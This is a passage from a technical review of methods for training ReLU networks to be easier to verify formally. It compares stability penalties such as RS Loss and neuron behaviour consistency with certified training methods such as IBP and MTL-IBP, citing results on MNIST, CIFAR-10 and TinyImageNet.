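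An ordinary ℓ₁ penalty was more competitive on the planning problem than on the two-variable functions. A weight of 0.0001 gave a solve time of 0.61 seconds and an error of 2.87, although 104 of the 125 neurons remained unstable. The weight needed careful tuning, because at 0.01 the error rose about tenfold. Tsay attributes this to the network collapsing to a nearly constant function, which a solver can minimise quickly but which is useless for planning.

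### Whether the comparison with RS Loss is fair

Tsay concludes that RS Loss consistently produces worse models than the distance penalty, and leaves it out of the planning experiments. The two-variable results support this conclusion at the penalty weights tried. On Ackley's function, RS Loss removed at most five of the 125 unstable neurons, and the solver never finished within the time limit.

But Tsay's search over weights seems to have stopped too early for RS Loss, because test error had barely changed and the effect on stability was still growing. For networks with two hidden layers trained on the Peaks function, another two-variable test function, RS Loss left 50.0, 46.7 and 40.2 unstable neurons as its weight rose from 0.0001 to 0.01. When converted to a mean over neurons, the weight that Xiao and colleagues used on MNIST was nearly 60 times the largest that Tsay tried, although the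 training losses differ.

A larger weight would probably help only some neurons. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* found that interval bounds over a whole input domain typically grow exponentially with depth. RS Loss is therefore most likely to saturate in late layers, where a larger weight would make little difference. RS Loss did remove a larger share of unstable neurons in shallow networks. On the Peaks function at a weight of 0.01, it removed 20% in two-layer networks and 11% in five-layer networks.

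RS Loss also did better on one larger network, which had three layers of 50 neurons and was used for a five-variable version of Ackley's function. At a weight of 0.01, it cut the solve time from 1,364 to 221 seconds. The solve time with the distance penalty was still much shorter, at 2.3 seconds with a weight of 0.0001.

Xiao and colleagues used RS Loss on small balls with an ℓ₁ penalty, whereas Tsay applied each penalty to the whole domain from the start and did not combine RS Loss with anything to narrow the bounds first. The comparison shows that RS Loss is a poor choice on its own when bounds are wide. Tsay did not train any image classifiers, so the comparison leaves open whether the distance penalty would beat RS Loss on them.

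A fairer test would raise each penalty's weight until all the networks had the same test error, then compare solve times. It would also include RS Loss combined with the width penalty, or applied to small boxes that grow to the full domain during training. If the distance penalty still gave the shortest solve times, its steady gradient would be the likely reason.

### Neuron behaviour consistency

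Every penalty so far needs bounds on the hidden neurons, and interval bounds are loose in deep networks. Liu and colleagues' method, neuron behaviour consistency, avoids bounds by comparing how the neurons behave on the training image x and a nearby image x′. It uses a smooth measure of similarity because the ideal measure, the number of neurons that keep the same state on both images, has no useful gradient.

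One training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball of radius ε around x.
2. Take gradient steps, as in a PGD attack, towards the x′ on which the layers respond most differently from how they respond to x.
3. For each hidden layer, compute the cosine similarity between its pre-activations on x and on x′. This is 1 if the two lists of values are proportional, and it falls as they diverge.
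4. Add up the similarities, giving more weight to smaller layers, and subtract the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, which measures how much the predicted probabilities differ.
5. Multiply this score by a weight β and subtract it from the ordinary classification loss on x.

With zᵢ for the pre-activations of layer i on x and zᵢ′ for those on x′, the training loss is:

loss(x, y) − β·[Σ cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/2^rᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))]

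Here rᵢ is the layer's rank by size, so the smallest hidden layer has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Liu and colleagues constrain the large middle layers less because they extract complex features. In a small test on MNIST, giving all layers equal weight raised the share of stable neurons from 86% to 90% but lowered clean accuracy from 98.6% to 97.6%.

Cosine similarity is a rough substitute for counting the neurons that change state. Suppose the pre-activations of a two-neuron layer change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1). The second neuron switches off, but the similarity is 0.9998. If they change from (1, 3) to (3, 1), neither neuron switches, yet the similarity is 0.6. The penalty therefore discourages large changes in pre-activations, whether or not they cross zero. This may still be useful, because neurons whose pre-activations change less tend to have narrower ranges and tighter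 relaxations.

The method does not guarantee that a verifier will prove the neurons stable. The attack searches a ball of radius ε for one image that disturbs all the layers together, and a particular neuron may switch only somewhere else in the ball. Even if a neuron never switches, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove it. The method also still depends on ε, because the attack searches only within that radius.

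### Results across perturbation radii

Liu and colleagues trained MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3 and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three radii, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The two small networks have 4,804 ReLUs each and differ in filter size, while the large one has 48,064. They compared their method with RS Loss, adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

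| Network | Radius | Proved: RS Loss | Proved: PGD | Proved: TRADES | Proved: consistency | Stable: RS Loss | Stable: PGD | Stable: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4×4 filters | 0.1 | 96.4% | 95.0% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 68.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| | 0.2 | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 92.2% | 25.2% | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| | 0.3 | 7.0% | 35.5% | 29.4% | 60.1% | 2.4% | 40.7% | 47.8% |
| Small, 5×5 filters | 0.1 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 65.9% | 81.5% | 86.6% |
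| | 0.2 | 71.8% | 71.3% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 20.5% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| | 0.3 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 13.3% | 47.4% | 1.4% | 37.2% | 53.9% |
| Large | 0.1 | 86.0% | 87.8% | 94.5% | 96.6% | 48.4% | 69.3% | 92.1% |
| | 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 46.3% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 68.7% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |

The advantage of neuron behaviour consistency grows with the radius and the size of the network. At a radius of 0.1, the small networks are easy to verify regardless of training method. At 0.2 on the large network, the verifier proved 46.3% of properties with consistency training and 1.5% with RS Loss. Clean accuracy was 99.0% and 99.3% respectively, and PGD accuracy was 96.0% for both, so resistance to the attack does not explain the gap.

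At a radius of 0.2, 68.7% of the large network's neurons were stable, but about 15,000 were still unstable, far too many to split in 120 seconds. Most of these proofs must therefore have relied on relaxed bounds that were tight enough with little branching, so having fewer on-off choices can only partly explain them. At a radius of 0.3, more than half the neurons were stable, but the verifier proved nothing, evidently because the bounds were too loose.

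Results were more mixed on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. On the two small networks, RS Loss led to slightly or moderately more proofs in five of the six combinations of network and radius. On the large network, consistency training again led to far more proofs, with 42.4% of properties proved at a radius of 0.2, compared with 0.8% for RS Loss.

### The RS Loss baseline on MNIST

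In eight of the nine MNIST rows, the network trained with RS Loss had a smaller share of stable neurons than the one trained with plain adversarial training, and in the ninth neither had any. RS Loss is meant to increase that share, so the RS Loss baseline should be checked.

Liu and colleagues trained every network for 400 passes over the data. They do not say whether the original settings they used for RS Loss included the ℓ₁ penalty, the two kinds of pruning and the gradual increase in radius. On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with RS Loss usually had about as many stable neurons as adversarially trained networks, or more, so the code probably worked.

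The MNIST result still differs greatly from the original. About 98% of neurons were stable in the small network that Xiao and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3. At the same radius, Liu and colleagues found only 2.4% and 1.4% stable neurons in small networks with the same number of ReLUs. The bounds were computed with different verifiers, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Clean accuracy was also higher in the new experiment, at about 99% compared with 97.3% in the original, which suggests that the penalty may have hardly constrained the network.

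Saturation, which may also explain the large network's result, would explain both signs. The results for networks trained with both penalties are consistent with this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained these networks with RS Loss for 200 passes, then added the consistency penalty for another 200. The table shows the share of properties proved, with the combined figures calculated from the reported changes.

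| Network | Radius | RS Loss | Consistency | Both | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 4×4 filters | 0.2 | 79.0% | 92.2% | 88.4% | 95.4% |
| | 0.3 | 7.0% | 60.1% | 79.4% | |
| Small, 5×5 filters | 0.2 | 71.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 96.4% |
| | 0.3 | 3.9% | 47.4% | 79.0% | |
| Large | 0.2 | 1.5% | 46.3% | 88.5% | 98.8% |
| | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.9% | |

Adding RS Loss to the consistency penalty raised the share from 46.3% to 88.5% on the large network, which suggests that RS Loss contributes something. The consistency penalty may narrow the ranges until RS Loss has a gradient again. However, the combined training also includes the adversarial attack from the RS Loss recipe, which could explain part of the gain. Combining consistency with plain adversarial training gave nearly as much on the large network at radius 0.2 (83.4%), but only 4.4% at 0.3, compared with 38.9% with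 RS Loss included. RS Loss therefore seems to matter most at 0.3, the largest radius.

The gap between 46.3% and 1.5% is evidence that the consistency penalty works without careful preparation, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty is better than RS Loss used as intended. Combining the two penalties looks more promising than using either alone for the large network, where clean accuracy was only half a point lower than with RS Loss. On the small networks it was about three points lower.

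### Tests at matched accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the methods' default settings produced networks with quite different clean accuracies, which made their verification results hard to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an ordinarily trained network with each method, adjusting the settings until clean accuracy fell in a chosen range. They used a radius of 2/255 for both training and verification, and ran verification on 200 images with a limit of 180 seconds per image.

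| Network | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Images proved robust (of 200) | Stable neurons | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165,000 parameters | RS Loss | 69.3% | 89 | 60.9% | 56.7% |
| | Consistency | 69.0% | 92 | 77.6% | 56.4% |
| | RS Loss | 75.0% | 3 | 8.5% | 26.4% |
| | Consistency | 75.0% | 66 | 46.3% | 56.1% |
| 338,000 parameters | RS Loss | 74.4% | 83 | 49.4% | 61.4% |
| | Consistency | 74.0% | 91 | 56.8% | 61.3% |
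| | RS Loss | 79.3% | 2 | 3.7% | 28.4% |
| | Consistency | 79.3% | 24 | 26.3% | 57.2% |
| 2.5 million parameters | RS Loss | 78.0% | 5 | 21.9% | 61.2% |
| | Consistency | 77.0% | 51 | 80.1% | 66.7% |
| | RS Loss | 83.7% | 0 | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| | Consistency | 83.3% | 2 | 5.6% | 61.0% |

In the lower accuracy range, RS Loss trails the consistency penalty by only three and eight images on the two smaller networks. These differences could be chance, since each row describes a single trained network. RS Loss also produced more stable neurons there than adversarial training did, as expected. On the largest network, the consistency penalty leads by 51 images to 5, although its clean accuracy was a point lower.

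In the higher accuracy range, the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability. The networks trained with RS Loss withstood the PGD attack on only 26% to 30% of images, about half as many as the consistency networks, so a verifier could not have proved them robust on most images. Fine-tuning evidently preserved their clean accuracy by reducing their robustness. The consistency penalty kept much more robustness at the same clean accuracy, which is an advantage separate from faster verification.

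Making more neurons stable can speed up verification without increasing the number of properties proved. In a test with 50 images on the smallest CIFAR-10 network, raising the weight β from 3 to 9 increased the share of stable neurons from 60.9% to 74.3% and cut the average verification time from 39.9 to 19.4 seconds. However, the share of properties proved fell from 34% to 32%, and clean accuracy fell from 70% to 66%.

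### Choosing a penalty

Which penalty works best depends mostly on how wide the neurons' ranges are at the start of training and on whether the property covers a small ball or a whole input domain. No study has compared all these penalties on the same networks, so the suggestions below are based on both the experiments and how the gradients behave.

| Penalty | Suitable case | Extra work in training | Main drawback |
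|---|---|---|---|
| RS Loss | Small image classifier, with an ℓ₁ penalty and a gradually increasing radius | Interval bounds at each step | Almost no gradient on wide ranges |
| NRS Loss | Network with batch normalisation | Interval or linear bounds at each step | Still saturates; small gains in the published tests |
| Distance to stability | Wide ranges, where the number of binary variables limits the solver | Interval bounds at each step | Tsay tested it only on small regression networks; leaves neurons at the edge of stability |
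| Bound width | Small network embedded in an optimisation problem | Interval bounds at each step | Restricts neurons that are already stable |
| Bound width with relaxation gap | Small network that many later optimisation runs will reuse | Linear programs; training takes 4 to 10 times as long | Accuracy falls quickly at higher weights |
| Neuron behaviour consistency | Large image classifier, where interval bounds are too loose | A multi-step attack at each step | No guarantee that the verifier will find the neurons stable |

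## Stability penalties compared with certified training

The main objection to a stability penalty is that it may be unnecessary. Certified training minimises a loss computed from bounds on the network's worst-case output, so it trains the network directly for provable accuracy, and it also makes many neurons stable. Xiao and colleagues reported evidence for this objection themselves. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, their network had a provable accuracy of 20.27%, while certified training by Mirman and colleagues had reached 35.20%. The certified network was also more accurate on clean images, at 54.20% against 40.45%.

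The two tests differed slightly. Mirman and colleagues used a radius of 7.65/255 and only 500 images, which gives a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Neither difference is likely to explain the 15-point gap. The verifier's time limit does not explain it either, because the verifier found adversarial examples for more than 77% of the images on the RS Loss network. The gap was smaller in easier settings: about 6 points on CIFAR-10 at roughly 2/255, 2 points on MNIST at 0.1, and 1 point on MNIST at 0.3, where it could be due to chance.

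### Training on interval output bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of certified training, uses interval arithmetic to bound each label's score. It then applies the usual classification loss to the worst case these bounds allow, where the correct label's score is at its lower bound and every other label's score is at its upper bound.

Suppose the correct label's score lies in [2, 4] and the scores of two rivals lie in [0, 1] and [1, 3]. The worst-case scores are 2, 1 and 3. Their cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is 1.41, compared with 0.37 at the midpoints of the intervals. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore pushes the correct label's lower bound of 2 up and the second rival's upper bound of 3 down. Once the correct label's lower bound exceeds every rival's upper bound, the intervals alone prove the network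 robust at that image, without a search.

The intervals are usually far too wide for this at the start of training. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, by Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues, describes the standard remedy, due to Gowal and colleagues. Training begins with the ordinary loss on clean images, gradually shifts half the weight to the interval loss, and increases the perturbation radius from zero.

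*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced part of the problem to the initial weights. Under a common initialisation, each layer multiplies the average interval width by about √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For a layer with 32,768 inputs, this factor is about 45. Drawing the weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n instead makes the factor 1. This initialisation might also help RS Loss, whose gradient vanishes on wide ranges.

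### Stability from neurons that are always off

The interval loss has no stability term, but it penalises wide intervals, and a narrow interval is less likely to contain zero. Shi and colleagues observed that almost all neurons are unstable when training begins and that most gradually become active or inactive. For one small MNIST architecture, Tjeng and colleagues counted 121 unstable neurons after certified training and about 101 after training with RS Loss, so certified training can stabilise nearly as many neurons without a separate penalty.

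However, the interval loss favours one kind of stability. The table compares three neurons whose pre-activation ranges are equally wide.

| Neuron | Pre-activation range | Output range | Output width | RS Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stably inactive | [−2.5, −0.5] | [0, 0] | 0 | −0.98 |
| Unstable | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 |
| Stably active | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] | 2 | −0.98 |

RS Loss treats the two stable neurons alike. In the interval calculation, the inactive neuron passes no uncertainty to the next layer, while the active one passes on twice as much as the unstable one. The gradient of the interval loss also favors inactive neurons. An unstable neuron's output always has a lower bound of zero, so slightly raising the lower bound of its pre-activation has no effect on later layers, while reducing the upper bound can tighten their bounds. The interval loss can therefore push an unstable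 neuron toward being inactive, but only other parts of training, such as the loss on clean images, can push it toward being active.

Shi and colleagues found this imbalance toward inactive neurons in practice, and it was worse when they increased the radius quickly. Too many inactive neurons block gradients and reduce the network's capacity, because a neuron that is off around every training image contributes nothing to the output.

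Their remedy has two parts. Batch normalisation after every layer moves the centres of the ranges towards zero, and a penalty then balances the two stable states. For each layer, let c be the centre of a neuron's range:

α = (sum of c over stably active neurons) / (−sum of c over stably inactive neurons)

A second ratio, β, compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. The penalty, averaged over layers, is:

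[max(τ − min(α, 1/α), 0) + max(τ − min(β, 1/β), 0)] / τ

The tolerance τ is between 0 and 1. If the active centres add up to 1 and the inactive ones to −4, then α = 0.25. With τ = 0.5, the α part of that layer's penalty is 0.5, and it is zero when α is between 0.5 and 2. The penalty leaves out unstable neurons, and its weight shrinks to zero as the radius reaches its full value.

The ratios measure how much each group contributes, not how many neurons it has. In α, one active neuron with a centre of 4 balances forty inactive ones with centres of −0.1, so the β term has to account for the difference.

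On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding the balancing penalty to the other improvements raised clean accuracy from 46.92% to 48.28% and certified accuracy from 33.26% to 34.42%, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. With 70 epochs, it raised both by less than 0.2 points, although the imbalance is worse on short schedules. Batch normalisation had a larger effect, improving plain interval training over 160 epochs from 42.92% to 46.20% clean accuracy and from 30.57% to 32.99% certified accuracy.

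A count of stable neurons does not distinguish neurons that are always active from those that are always inactive. Stably inactive neurons are the easiest for an exact verifier because they disappear from the problem along with their weights, but they may also be wasted capacity. Reporting the two counts separately would show which kind of stability a method produces. This also makes sense for RS Loss. It is symmetrical for a single neuron, but in a deep network it also depends on interval widths in later layers, which inactive neurons reduce.

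### Adversarial training with an area penalty

De Palma and colleagues developed a method that sits between RS Loss and certified training. IBP-R, short for IBP regularisation, trains on attacked images and penalises the area of each neuron's triangle relaxation, with bounds from interval arithmetic. Leaving aside the gradual start of training, its loss is:

loss(x′, y) + ρ·Σ ½·max(−l, 0)·max(u, 0) + λ·‖θ‖₁

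The attack searches for x′ in a ball at least 1.6 times as wide as the one the verifier will check. A network that resists this wider attack should have a larger margin in the smaller ball, and the area penalty keeps the relaxation tight enough for branch and bound to prove robustness there. The bounds computed during training do not have to prove robustness.

Unlike RS Loss, the area penalty acts most strongly on wide ranges. Its slope with respect to each bound has magnitude 2 at (−4, 4) but 0.005 at (−0.01, 0.01). The penalty therefore does little to stabilize a nearly stable neuron, but the verifier can often relax such a neuron with little loss of precision.

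A variant drops the penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds, since no relaxation can prove the network robust on that image. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74%, while provable accuracy changed by only 0.3 points.

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP-R reached 78.19% clean and 61.97% provable accuracy. This was level with COLT, an earlier method that attacks relaxed versions of the hidden layers one stage at a time, but IBP-R trained in less than a third of the time. IBP-R was also far ahead of the published RS Loss result and of certified training by Shi and colleagues (66.84% and 52.85%). At 8/255, Shi and colleagues' method proved more images robust than IBP-R (34.42% compared with 27.87%), but it used a network about eight times as large.

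The proofs for IBP-R networks took much more computation than interval bounds. With a limit of 1,800 seconds and the faster of the branching rules tested, verifying an image at 2/255 took 113 seconds on average, and the verifier timed out on 5.7% of the correctly classified images it was run on. At 8/255, the average was 237 seconds and the timeout rate was 12.6%.

### Losses that mix attacks and intervals

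Later methods combine the adversarial and interval losses more closely:

- SABR computes interval bounds on a small box inside the full ball, placed around a point found by an attack. The intervals are much narrower, but they no longer cover every permitted image.
- TAPS passes intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack in the second part. The attack tends to underestimate the worst case, which offsets the overestimate from the intervals.
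- MTL-IBP adds the two losses directly, as (1 − α)·adversarial loss + α·interval loss.

None of these training losses is a guaranteed bound, so a verifier must still prove robustness after training. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP needs a heavier interval term at 8/255 than at 2/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) set the term's weight α to 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The small weight at 2/255 was enough for branch and bound to finish most proofs, which may also explain why IBP-R works well at that radius and falls behind at 8/255.

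Even with current verifiers, networks still need some training that makes them easier to verify. De Palma trained a network at 2/255 using only PGD attacks and an ℓ₁ penalty. It had 88.23% clean accuracy and resisted a strong set of attacks on 73.26% of images, but the verifier proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust. For a network trained with a mixed loss, the verifier proved 64.4% of the same images robust, and clean accuracy was 81.55%.

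The two newest methods use such an adversarially trained network as a teacher. CC-Dist, from the same work, trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's predicted probabilities on attacked images and adds an interval loss. The table shows results from that 2026 comparison, plus the RS Loss figures from 2018. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, which here means provable accuracy.

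| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or a variant | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
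| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| RS Loss (2018) | 61.12% / 45.93% | 40.45% / 20.27% | – |

On MNIST, AD-CERT reached 98.53% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. The small RS Loss networks had reached 94.33% and 80.68%.

The large lead over RS Loss comes partly from much bigger networks, faster verifiers, and time limits longer than the 120 seconds that Xiao and colleagues allowed. Liu and colleagues provide a closer comparison, having verified RS Loss networks with alpha-beta-CROWN in 2024. Their best result at 2/255 was 89 of 200 images proved (44.5%), with 69.3% clean accuracy. Plain IBP proves about 11 percentage points more at similar clean accuracy, though still with a larger network.

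Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. Plain IBP is within 0.6 points of the best method in the table, and Mirman and colleagues had reported 35.20% by 2018 at a slightly smaller radius. At 8/255, the mixed losses have mainly recovered clean accuracy. In the same comparison, SortNet, whose different architecture limits how fast its output can change, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39%, so using ReLU networks may be part of what limits certified accuracy.

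Small differences between methods deserve little weight. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev that supplied most of the figures above, found that the claimed advantages of recent methods shrink considerably once older ones receive equally careful tuning. Even its own baselines may have room to improve. De Palma reran SABR on TinyImageNet and obtained 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified accuracy, against 30.58% and 20.96% in the table. (De Palma tuned settings on the evaluation images, a common practice in this field that makes all such results slightly optimistic.)

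Those reruns are also the fairest comparison of a bound-based penalty with the mixed losses, because every method used the same network design and verifier. The figures are averages over four runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38 ± 0.28% | 63.54 ± 0.46% | 41.13 ± 0.37% | 26.46 ± 0.85% |
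| MTL-IBP | 79.87 ± 0.31% | 63.21 ± 0.13% | 41.20 ± 0.39% | 26.37 ± 0.18% |
| IBP-R | 79.55 ± 0.20% | 60.84 ± 0.70% | 41.10 ± 0.76% | 25.95 ± 0.66% |

IBP-R matches the other two in clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about 2.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and not clearly different on TinyImageNet. De Palma left it out at radius 8/255 because its results were significantly worse. Penalising the relaxation is therefore nearly as good as a mixed loss at small radii, but not at large ones.

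None of these comparisons lists unstable neurons beside the accuracies, but *CTBENCH* reports that certified networks have sparser activations, with more neurons outputting zero, which is consistent with the bias towards always-off neurons. The AD-CERT results suggest that the lowest possible number of unstable neurons is not the best target. As the weight on the interval loss fell, clean accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose until it collapsed below a certain weight, and the best network still needed some branch and bound for verification.

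### Stability under other perturbations

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues measured stability across several kinds of training to study when a verifier can reuse part of one proof in another. For example, checking robustness to changes in a few pixels involves many related problems, one for each choice of pixels. If one proof covers a set of hidden values, the verifier can skip the later layers for any other problem whose values fall inside that set.

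This works only if mostly the same neurons are stable across the problems. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a chosen fraction of the problems. A neuron that is stable in 990 of 1,000 problems counts at a threshold of 99% but not at 100%. They used networks with seven layers of 200 neurons and generated 1,000 problems per image by letting between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels change freely.

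In the first layer, joint stability usually dropped quickly as the threshold rose, whatever the training method. Later layers were more consistent. Networks with certified training generally allowed more reuse than those with ordinary or adversarial training, but stability did not fully explain this difference. On CIFAR-10, the networks with ordinary or adversarial training had high joint stability in their early layers but still allowed little reuse, because the ranges differed too much between problems.

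The study also shows that certified training for one kind of perturbation may not make a network easier to verify against another. Das and colleagues left SABR and TAPS networks out of their main evaluation because they were much harder to verify when a few pixels could change freely. One incomplete verifier proved 44.5% of such problems on MNIST for a network trained with CURE, a form of certified training for several kinds of perturbation, compared with 96.5% for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10 the order reversed, with 94.8% for CURE and 54.3% for the ordinary network. These results cover only ten images per network, and the networks differ in size.

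### The case for a separate penalty

Xiao and colleagues argue that their approach is universal because an engineer can add the penalty to any training procedure, and the resulting network should be easier for any exact verifier to check. At the time, certified networks often depended on the relaxation used in training. For example, one relaxation-based verifier was much less effective on networks trained with another group's method.

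The penalty can be added to any differentiable loss, but whether it helps depends on the loss. It worked with adversarial training in the original experiments and with ordinary training in experiments by Xu, Mozumder and colleagues. Area penalties can also be combined with distillation. In De Palma's experiments, adding a teacher to IBP-R at 2/255 raised average clean accuracy from 79.55% to 80.96% and certified accuracy from 60.84% to 61.74%, although the gain in certified accuracy could be due to chance.

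Adding a stability penalty to certified training is less promising. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lee and colleagues that RS Loss did not improve certified training. In pruning experiments by Li, Chen and colleagues, RS Loss lowered provable accuracy, and only their normalised version raised it slightly. These results would be expected if the interval loss already narrows the ranges that the penalty acts on.

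Other bound-based penalties can still make certified training faster. Morawiecki and colleagues added the squared width of every layer's intervals to the interval loss. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the share of images not proven robust was more than 20 percentage points lower than with the interval loss alone, at similar clean accuracy. On MNIST, training with the penalty converged when they increased the radius 2.5 times as fast as usual, while training without it did not. They note that successful interval training narrows the hidden intervals anyway, so the penalty mainly speeds up this narrowing.

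The argument about other properties is stronger in principle. A certified loss requires a statement about the output, such as "the correct label scores highest". RS Loss requires only a set of inputs, so one trained network could be used to verify several properties over the same inputs. A network inside an optimisation problem, for example, has no correct label. Tsay's experiments directly support using penalties in this setting, although RS Loss itself did poorly.

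There is less evidence about robustness to other perturbations. Xiao and colleagues say that their method can be applied to broader sets of perturbations, but their experiments test only small changes to every pixel. Like SABR and TAPS, a stability penalty computes its bounds over one chosen set of inputs, so it could also fail to carry over to other perturbations. To use it for few-pixel changes, an engineer would have to compute the bounds over those changes during training.

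### Which to use

For an image classifier that must be provably robust at a known radius, certified training is the better choice. The evidence is clear at large radii, where a mixed loss such as MTL-IBP gives better clean accuracy than plain IBP with similar provable accuracy. Plain IBP is still useful when proofs must be very fast, because interval bounds alone can verify many images in about the time of two passes through the network. At small radii, the area penalty of De Palma and colleagues is a reasonable alternative for someone who already has an adversarial training pipeline and enough compute to run branch and bound.

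A stability penalty makes more sense than certified training when the training objective has to stay as it is, as in regression, or when the network will be embedded in an optimisation problem. It also suits small classifiers that need exact answers at small radii, as the tests with MN-BaB on MNIST showed. If verification still times out on networks trained with mixed losses, adding a penalty is worth testing, but the results with plain certified training give little reason to expect a large gain.
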